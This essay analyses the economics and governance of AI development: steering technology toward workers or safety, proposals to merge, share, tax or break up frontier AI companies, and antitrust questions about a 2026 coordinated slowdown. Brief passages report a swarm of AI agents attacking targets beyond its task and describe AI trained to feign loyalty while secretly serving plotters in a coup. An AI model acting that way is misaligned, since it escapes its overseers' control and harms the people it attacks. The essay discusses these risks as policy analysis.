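Infrastructure, regulations, skills and past investments can keep a technology in place, as can habit and past research. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and energy, describes how these four have grown up around fossil fuels and make the fuels hard to replace. Something similar may be happening in AI, where companies have committed to years of spending on data centers for ever larger general models.

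### Two tools for an aircraft mechanic

Daron Acemoglu has spent much of the past decade applying this theory to AI, mainly out of concern for jobs. In "The Wrong Kind of AI?", Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that companies were putting too much effort into replacing workers and too little into creating new tasks for them. *Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, makes a similar argument about the past thousand years of technology. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarizes Acemoglu's remedies as equal taxes on labor and capital, different priorities for researchers, and democratic oversight.

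Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine three tools for repairing aircraft. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it, which makes a mechanic's training less valuable. Another makes that training more valuable by helping trained mechanics diagnose faults and creating realistic cases for them to practice on. An airline could use either tool to keep its planes flying.

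A company may choose the first tool even if it is less productive. Suppose an airline's trained mechanics produce work worth 100 and earn 60, leaving 40 for the owners. Untrained workers with the first tool produce only 90 but earn 40, leaving the owners 50. Acemoglu and colleagues report evidence that companies do aim automation at tasks that pay workers unusually well.

AI developers have their own reasons to favor automation. They already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups design products that large technology companies will want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that treats AGI as the field's highest goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to develop tools for workers AGI would replace. If enough companies think this way, the tools don't get built and automation advances faster, so the belief is partly self-fulfilling.

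Of the nine policies they propose, government purchasing looks the most powerful. In 2023 public insurance programs paid for $2.1 trillion of American health care, so the government could create a large market for AI that helps nurses and doctors. A 2009 law did something similar for electronic health records by rewarding hospitals that used them and penalizing those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records then rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade.

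They also think that federal funding for AI research, at nearly $3 billion a year, is enough to make a difference. This seems optimistic for frontier models, since Anthropic alone has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It is more plausible for neglected topics, such as designing AI that improves workers' decisions.

Their case for assistants rests partly on AI being unreliable. They argue that a tool has to be almost perfect to replace an expert, but can make mistakes and still be useful for advising one. They doubted that AGI was close, but seven months later OpenAI called its GPT-6 Astra model the start of the AGI era. As AI becomes more reliable, employers can more easily do without the expert, and assistants become harder to sell to them. Policy could still make assistants more profitable, but it would take stronger measures.

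Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering technology does more good when the social safety net works badly, because it is then harder to compensate people who lose their jobs. They also find that as AI makes labor less valuable, steering becomes more useful up to a point, after which it becomes less useful and governments do better to redistribute income. Any steering that continues should then aim to improve people's lives rather than make them more productive.

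In slides for a 2022 talk on the same work, Korinek and Stiglitz urged other economists not to be fatalistic, because progress is "not exogenous but (for now, at least) driven by human decisions". The caveat matters more now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, although people still decide what those systems work on.

### Slower use where the danger is greater

Acemoglu's work on jobs mostly does not cover catastrophes. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. They find that people should usually adopt such a technology slowly at first and faster later.

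For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous. If it is safe, any business that uses it gains 10. If it is dangerous, a translation business loses 50 and a power grid operator loses 150. Translation businesses would gain 4 on average, so they should start using it now. Grid operators would lose 6 on average, so they should wait. If a few years of evidence lower the estimated chance of danger to 5 percent, grid operators would gain 2 on average, and they should adopt it too.

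Grid operators might not wait, however, because most of the 150 in damage would fall on people who lose their electricity. Acemoglu and Lensman found that a rule that treats every industry alike would help but generally not be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they prefer a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries.

They also found that, in this model, faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because a more powerful system would then do more harm if it turned out to be dangerous. By contrast, people who want to speed up the use of AI often cite its rapid improvement in support.

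These rules concern how people use a technology, but they could also affect what companies invent. If a rule bars grid operators from using autonomous AI for five years, developers have a smaller market for it and more reason to work on something the operators are allowed to buy.

### Which technology should come first?

AI safety has its own version of this idea. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. Bostrom took the arrival of powerful technologies largely as given, because he thought it was probably impossible to stop a profitable one for good, but he believed people could influence when and in what order they arrive.

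Twenty years later, Jonas Sandbrink and several colleagues distinguished three kinds of protective technology. The examples from AI show how different they are:

- **Safety technologies** make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as a method of detecting deception in an AI model might.
- **Defensive technologies** protect against its effects. AI that repairs security flaws before hackers find them is one example.
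- **Substitutes** do the same job with less risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

The energy model suggests that these need different kinds of support. Like clean energy, a substitute for dangerous AI might need only temporary help if customers came to prefer it. How likely they are to prefer it depends on how well it can replace the dangerous kind. A system that only makes predictions might suit a drug researcher but not a company that wants an agent to run its accounts.

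Safety research is more like research that makes dirty machines pollute less, so it may need support for as long as companies use the dangerous models. Companies will pay for some of this work because customers want models that follow instructions, but they have less reason to pay for methods that mainly protect everyone else.

Safety technologies can also make a dangerous technology more popular. Aghion and colleagues call improvements in the fuel efficiency of combustion engines "grey" innovations because they reduce pollution per mile but also make dirty cars cheaper to run, so total pollution could rise or fall. In AI, training on human feedback made models better at following instructions and less offensive, which also helped turn them into products with hundreds of millions of users. Anyone applying differential technological development therefore has to consider how much a method speeds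 up AI as well as how much safer it makes AI.

Timing matters more for catastrophes than for most problems economists study with this theory. Clean energy that arrives ten years late still helps, but a method for controlling superintelligence is useless once control is lost. Safety research may also slow the race, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### One model with many uses

AI is harder to sort into kinds than engine technology. An engineer knows whether a new part is for an electric motor or a combustion engine, and patent offices mostly put the two in different classes. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different way of using the same one. The mechanic's assistant and the tool for untrained workers could run on the same general model, so a subsidy for the assistant might help pay for the model that makes the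 mechanic unnecessary.

Governments can still steer the products built on an AI model. In the United States, mechanics without a certificate have to work under someone who has one, so an airline could not hand all its repairs to untrained workers using an AI tool. A government that wanted more AI tools that assist workers could keep such rules, buy these tools for public hospitals and schools, or stop taxing companies more heavily for hiring people than for buying software.

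But steering which products get built may do little about loss of control. A model's most dangerous abilities come from its training, before any hospital or airline decides how to use it. The drug evidence is discouraging, since a bigger market for certain drugs did not redirect the science behind them. AI companies may be more responsive, because the same company often does the research and sells the product. If customers paid much less for autonomous agents, companies would have less reason to train models to act alone.

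A more direct policy would tax or restrict dangerous features, such as the ability to act for long periods without supervision. A carbon tax works because governments can measure how much carbon a fuel contains. Nobody can yet measure a model's danger that accurately, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests show. Governments could instead tax computing power, which is easier to measure, but this would slow both safe and dangerous research.

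### Would governments choose well?

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody can reliably tell which technologies will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues say that only technologies that create new tasks are clearly good for workers. They see technologies that let less skilled people do expert work as mixed, because these reduce what experts can charge. Gans points out that education has the same effect. When few people could read, those who could did very well, yet hardly anyone thinks that teaching everyone to read was bad for workers.

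*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, agrees with Gans. It adds that millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs shape a technology's effects on jobs, so a plan designed in Washington is unlikely to work.

Acemoglu argues in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that markets can be biased toward the wrong kind of technology, and that a government can correct the bias without choosing the winners. He accepts that competing companies and scientists are best at trying out new ideas, and he does not expect officials to know which industries have the best prospects. A carbon tax corrects the bias by making pollution expensive, and leaves companies to find the best alternative.

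Governments already influence which kinds of AI get built, whether they mean to or not. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American tax code taxes employers much more heavily for hiring people than for buying algorithms to replace them. Removing this difference would favor AI that assists workers less than the current code favors AI that replaces them. Some of their other proposals are harder to defend. They want to loosen licensing rules so that nurses with AI can do some of the work of doctors, and Gans remarks that doctors won't think this is good for workers.

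Gans thinks economists should first identify an externality, a cost that the market leaves out, as they did with pollution. By this standard, the case for steering AI toward safety is stronger than the case for steering it toward jobs, because the risk of a catastrophe is an externality. The size of that cost is much less clear, and a government that misjudged it could hold back useful AI or do little to reduce the danger.

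### What if other countries do not follow?

A country that steers its companies away from dangerous AI may worry that foreign rivals will build it anyway. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the energy paper, models a similar problem with two groups of countries. The best policy is still global, but if clean energy is a good enough substitute for dirty energy, regulation in the rich North alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster.

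This could carry over to AI if other countries mostly copy the leader. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within four months, and Chinese companies might copy a safer design as quickly if it were also cheaper or better. They would have little reason to copy one that was only safer. They might even gain from developing the dangerous kind, because American companies would no longer be competing to sell it.

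Large markets can also influence foreign companies directly. In the study of car patents, a company responded to fuel prices in all its important markets, so American fuel prices could affect what Toyota invented in Japan. A Chinese AI company that hoped to sell to European hospitals would have a reason to build systems those hospitals were allowed to buy. European rules would have much less influence on a company whose main customer was the Chinese army.

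## Which safety proposals would change the structure of the AI industry?

Some safety proposals would change the structure of the AI industry by reducing the number of developers, sharing out the winner's profits, giving the public ownership, or making developers pay for the risks they create. Taxes, subsidies and purchasing rules can change what AI companies build, but they leave the same companies competing under the same owners.

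### One developer instead of several

Some people propose replacing the competing companies with a single national, allied or global project, so that the developer has no rivals to race against. OpenAI once promised something similar on a smaller scale, when it said it would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and help it instead.

A national project would not end the international race and might speed it up. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the wartime Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. By late 2026 the US government had not merged or replaced the country's AI companies.

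A "CERN for AI" would copy the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested one in 2017, and others have since used the name for different plans. A shared laboratory slows a race only if governments also stop companies from doing the same work elsewhere. CERN needs no such ban because no company wants its own particle collider. In 2025 the European Commission compared its planned €20 billion fund for AI computing centers to CERN, but companies that use these centers will still compete.

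*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), a proposal from AI safety, centers on a ban on training advanced AI outside a single multinational consortium. Member states would order cloud computing providers to block any other training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would deny advanced chips to countries that didn't join. The consortium would first try to build models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. It would then slowly make them more capable, stopping whenever it couldn't prove they were safe. All members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, which would give countries without an AI industry a reason to join.

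A company that waits for proof of safety today falls behind its competitors, but the consortium would have no legal competitors. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, says the limit on computing power would let the consortium work "without getting locked into a dangerous race to godlike AI".

That limit would be hard to maintain. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly three times as much computing power as the plan allows, for about $6 million in chip time. That year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a language model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a limit set in October 2023 would have to be about 27 times lower by December 2026 to block equally capable models. A training run at that lower limit costs perhaps $100,000 in rented chips, so inspectors would have to watch many companies and universities.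 Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the limit over time. They did not discuss whether a ban was politically feasible, and no government has adopted their plan.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers another precedent. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members paid for the system and received a return on their investment, while private companies competed for contracts to build the equipment. Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system, so the United States began with about 60 percent, but important decisions also needed some of its allies' votes. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent.

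William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, modeled his own plan on Intelsat. A small group of democracies would build AGI together and ban frontier training outside the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he wrote that most of the gains come from combining a monopoly on developing AGI with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. No government has adopted this plan either.

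Intelsat is only a partial guide to ending a race. The United States founded it largely to score a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and win influence in developing countries. The Soviet Union set up its own smaller system in 1971. Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted more than a decade, until domestic and regional satellites and then fiber-optic cables took its customers. Its members privatized it in 2001. A rival AGI project could make an Intelsat-style arrangement pointless, which is a more serious threat than the commercial competition Intelsat faced from rival satellite networks.

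### Who would control the only developer?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because whoever controlled the only advanced AI would have enormous power.

Competing developers limit each other's power. They sell their best models because a rival would otherwise take their customers, so outsiders get powerful AI. They also employ people who understand the technology well enough to expose a competitor's misconduct. A single AI project would lack both checks, and it would probably work very closely with one government.

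*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, explains how this could end in a seizure of power. People who want to overthrow a government usually need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI that can do their work removes this obstacle. A leader could order the AI to obey one person, or engineers could train it to seem loyal to the state while secretly serving somebody else. With several developers, outsiders would have a better chance of detecting the secret loyalty, and the plotters might face AI systems as capable as their own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the more extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI might grow into a world government without a coup.

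Merging might not ease the race with China either. Pooling chips could lengthen the West's lead, which would make it safer to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own companies and trying harder to steal the project's models. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it harder to justify a pause.

Whether a merger is a good idea depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a third but raise the risk of a dictatorship from 3 to 10 percent. If the risk of losing control is 30 percent, the merger makes sense because it removes 10 points of risk and adds 7, but if the risk is 6 percent, it doesn't, because it removes only 2. Forethought put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent and admitted that its conclusion could easily be wrong.

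It preferred designs between the extremes. In one, a central project could train and test the largest models, then share them with private companies to adapt and sell. In another, several companies could keep developing models, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one.

### Sharing the prize

One proposal could leave several developers in place but make winning worth less to each of them. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In their illustration, a company owes nothing until its yearly profits pass 0.1 percent of world output. It then gives away 1 percent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any above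 10 percent. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, a company that made $2 trillion would give away $209 billion.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) found that companies would gain from signing such a clause in a wide range of situations, especially when competition is dangerous. Signing would cost a company very little now, but no frontier AI company has publicly done so.

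Whether such a promise slows a race depends on who gets the money. In the earlier two-company game, the company that gets ahead wins 90 percent of the prize. If both companies promise 40 percent of their winnings to charity, every payoff falls by the same proportion and they still race. But if the leader instead gives its rival 40 percent of its winnings, the split becomes 54 to 46, and neither company gains by racing.

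A cap on profits would have a more mixed effect, helping companies that trust each other to stay careful but not stopping a race that had already begun. If no company in this game may keep more than 50, a fast company with a careful rival can expect only 45, so it does better to be careful too. But a careful company with a fast rival still expects 9, compared with 40.5 if it joins the race.

OpenAI's real cap was much looser. Under the version introduced in 2019, its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still owns part of the company. The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

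### Public owners

Some critics of the AI industry want the public to own a large share of its companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales give half their stock to a public fund. He argued that "AI was not created out of thin air" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Newsday reported that a seven-member board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders expected the fund to pay each person about $1,000 a year at first, though he acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

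Sanders talks mostly about jobs and democratic control, but his fund might also weaken the race. An owner with half of every large AI company gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so it would have no more reason to race than the government that took over both companies in the two-company game. Some evidence suggests that companies compete less when they share owners. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that American airfares were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same investors held shares in competing airlines, although other economists dispute this. Weaker competition hurts airline passengers, but it might make an AI race less dangerous. However, presidents would choose the fund's board, and a president who wanted to beat China could appoint people who favored speed.

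Smaller stakes would change the industry's structure much less. President Trump said in June that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI proposed donating 1 to 5 percent of its stock to a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. An owner with 5 percent of the votes can block very little, but it profits when the company grows. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted the potential conflict of interest for a government that both owns shares in the company and regulates it.

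In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He wondered whether the companies were building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that people demand central control in every major technological revolution, always for the same reasons. That history does not show that the demand is always wrong, since few people want private companies to sell nuclear weapons. But the Atomic Energy Commission's record suggests that a government owner also needs an independent regulator.

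A public developer could also compete with private companies instead of replacing them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project designed for safety could lead its rivals to slow down. In 2025, Switzerland's two federal universities and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, a publicly funded language model. It is much weaker than the best private models, so it gives their developers little reason to change pace.

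### Making developers pay for the danger

Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work is influential in AI safety, argued in 2024 that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability to advanced AI. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, as people who use explosives already do. In most American accident cases, by contrast, victims have to prove that a company was careless.

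Catastrophes are especially hard to deter through liability because a company cannot pay more than it owns. In the two-company game, a fast company would choose to be careful only if it expected a bill of more than three times the whole prize, and the catastrophe would already have destroyed the prize. Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, through compulsory insurance and extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse.

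For example, a careless practice might have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a modest accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If a court added $10 billion to the damages for the modest accident, the practice would cost the company an extra $100 million on average, which equals the average cost to society of the disaster risk.

Insurance makes a company pay for the risks it takes even if nothing goes wrong. In the two-company game, if fast companies had to pay a premium of 32, each company would do better to be careful whatever its rival did. But insurers would have to identify the fast companies and estimate the risk of something that has never happened. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and other insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by shifting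 part of the cost to the public.

The European Union has adopted strict liability for more ordinary harms. A directive covering products sold after December 9, 2026 makes software companies, including AI developers, liable for defects that injure people or damage their property, though victims still have to prove the defect. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

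### Treating AI companies like railroads

Antimonopoly writers think that the AI industry has too little competition. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate chips, and just three, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman, who are both law professors, would borrow several tools from the law of railroads, telephones and other utilities:

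- **Separation:** in 1906 Congress stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favor their own goods over their customers'. A similar rule could stop a company from owning both a cloud business and the AI models that run on it.
- **Equal access:** chipmakers and cloud providers would have to serve all customers on the same terms.
- **Interoperability:** common standards would let a business switch from one company's model to another's, much as people can keep their telephone number when they change providers.
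- **Public and cooperative computing:** governments, universities and nonprofits would run data centers of their own.

Interoperability rules would make a lead in the race less valuable. Equal access would help new companies reach the frontier, but in Gan's model, adding a fourth company to the race makes a catastrophe more likely. Separation might slow everyone down, because Google and Microsoft could no longer use their cloud profits to pay for new models.

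Congress has not applied these rules to AI. The European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch since September 2025, which is a small part of what Narechania and Sitaraman want.

### Merge the companies or break them up?

Many safety writers and antimonopoly writers agree that AI companies have too much power and too little oversight, but they often want opposite industry structures because they fear different disasters. Safety writers who fear that one company's mistake could kill everyone have reason to want fewer companies, since each one adds another chance of a mistake. More competition makes sense to antimonopoly writers whose main fear is that a company will exploit its customers or corrupt politics, because it gives people alternatives. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists surveillance, damage to journalism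 and lost jobs among the harms of concentrated corporate power.

Antimonopoly advocates and people who fear superintelligence also disagree about how fast AI should advance. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman opposes leaving the largest American companies unregulated so that they can beat China, arguing that competition is a critical driver of innovation. Someone who fears superintelligence could agree that competition drives innovation and see that as a reason to merge the companies.

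Even so, the two sides sometimes recommend the same tools. Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, to stop it from gaining overwhelming power. The developer might also have to sell rivals complete copies of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Both rules resemble those that require railroads to give customers equal access.

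Utility law can also limit competition. Narechania and Sitaraman list avoiding "destructive competition" among its purposes, and Narechania has argued that machine learning resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Much as American regulators once protected AT&T's telephone monopoly, a government could license one or two companies to train the most dangerous models and require them to serve every business that builds on those models. This would leave few developers at the frontier but plenty of competition elsewhere. The license would also be very valuable, so the companies that held it would have a strong incentive to influence the regulator.

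| Proposal | Who supports it | Effect on the existing market | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | National security advisers and some people in AI safety | Could end competition within one country | Not adopted |
| MAGIC | AI safety | Bans private frontier development worldwide | Not adopted |
| Project modeled on Intelsat | AI safety | Ends frontier competition among members | Not adopted |
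| Windfall Clause | AI safety | Keeps competition, shares extreme profits | No known signatories |
| Capped profits | OpenAI | Keeps competition, limits investors' returns | Adopted in 2019, abolished in 2025 |
| Half-public ownership | Sanders, a critic | Keeps the companies, changes their owners | Bill introduced |
| Nationalization | Ackerman, a critic | Ends private ownership | Not adopted |
| Strict liability and insurance | Legal scholars, some in AI safety | Keeps competition, makes danger expensive | EU rules for defective products |
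| Antimonopoly rules | Critics of large technology companies | Adds competition, separates businesses | EU rules on switching cloud providers |

Critics are therefore wrong if they claim that AI safety thought works only within the existing market. MAGIC would outlaw private frontier development everywhere, a much sharper break with the market than Narechania and Sitaraman propose. Sanders would change who owns the companies but let them keep competing.

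The criticism is fairer as a description of what people in AI safety have achieved. Of the proposals in the table from AI safety or the companies, only OpenAI's cap reshaped a frontier company, and OpenAI gave it up under pressure from investors. Hausenloy and colleagues designed a world monopoly without explaining how to overcome the companies' resistance. Critics such as Sanders pay more attention to that resistance. He complained that AI companies can spend money to defeat politicians who oppose them.

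Some writers on AI safety would keep private companies and spread their shares among investors in many countries. They consider this more practical than a shared government project if AGI is only a few years away. Their worry about time is reasonable, because negotiators needed about two years to agree on Intelsat's first, temporary rules, and they did not have to shut down a large private industry first.

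## Should rival AI companies be allowed to slow down together?

American law partly requires AI companies to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic and OpenAI may each slow down for any reason, but if they agree to slow down together, the government or their own customers could sue them. In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption, which is a legal permission for competitors to make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid.

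### Why safety may not excuse an agreement

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and asking whether a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. It is unclear which approach a court would take to an agreement to improve AI more slowly.

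A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because, under the rule of reason, companies cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defends a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

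An AI company could more easily defend an agreement with its rivals under antitrust law if the agreement improved what its customers buy, as common tests for reliable agents might. The law therefore gives more protection to agreements on safety that the market already rewards than to those that mainly lower the chance of a global catastrophe.

Regulators also have reasons to distrust companies that agree to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers, who later settled, of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than one that protects the public, but a badly designed agreement could delay safety research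 too.

### Two early analyses

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, examined ways for AI companies to cooperate, including OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival. They considered which might break competition law, mainly in Europe, and how to reduce the legal risk. European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions: it must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. A six-week delay to fix a flaw that several models share might pass. An open-ended slowdown by every leading company would have more trouble with the last two conditions.

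Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a more specific scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all resume only after studying the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which carry different legal risks. In the first, each developer faces public pressure to pause but decides for itself. This is the safest version under antitrust law because there is no agreement, but a developer can ignore the pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause, which is the kind of promise that section 1 covers. In the third, one auditor tests every developer's models, but the developers still agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires testing and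 pausing, so no private agreement is necessary. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but named antitrust law as a major obstacle.

### Nine hours in September

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. In January he had called substantial slowing untenable and criticized people who, in 2023 and 2024, "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" (*The Adolescence of Technology*).

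Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

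His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
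3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The second step departs most from Amodei's position in January. He had already wanted a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but now he also wanted those companies to limit their speed. He still treated part of the international race as fixed, since he wanted to keep the American lead.

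Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This counts against the view that none of them could even discuss slowing down, but they did not name a speed, a date or a penalty.

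### The lawsuit

Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver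 as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They want an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to something. Four executives can all think AI is moving too fast without promising each other anything, and Altman's remark about not waiting could refer to ordinary work on safety standards. Lehane's statement may be more damaging, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks.

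According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which private companies settle among themselves whether to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if self-serving companies controlled its safety.

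### An accord without a speed limit

Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone.

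The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race.

Under the accord, the competing companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's support would not necessarily protect them in an antitrust case. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had tacitly approved it. Ordinary safety standards are probably legal, but a secret understanding at one of these meetings to delay new models might not be.

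### Amodei's proposals for a law

By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and government power to pace the most advanced AI, including by blocking risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would allow at most four to six steps a year, however fast the models could work.

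Anthropic's CEO still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thought AI could be built safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training. A company needs no exemption to do this alone.

The essay also explained how Amodei thinks a race to the top works. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few such messages, he wrote, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This legal tactic uses competition for staff to improve safety. But he admitted it works best for the company in the lead, and that taking the lead also speeds up the field.

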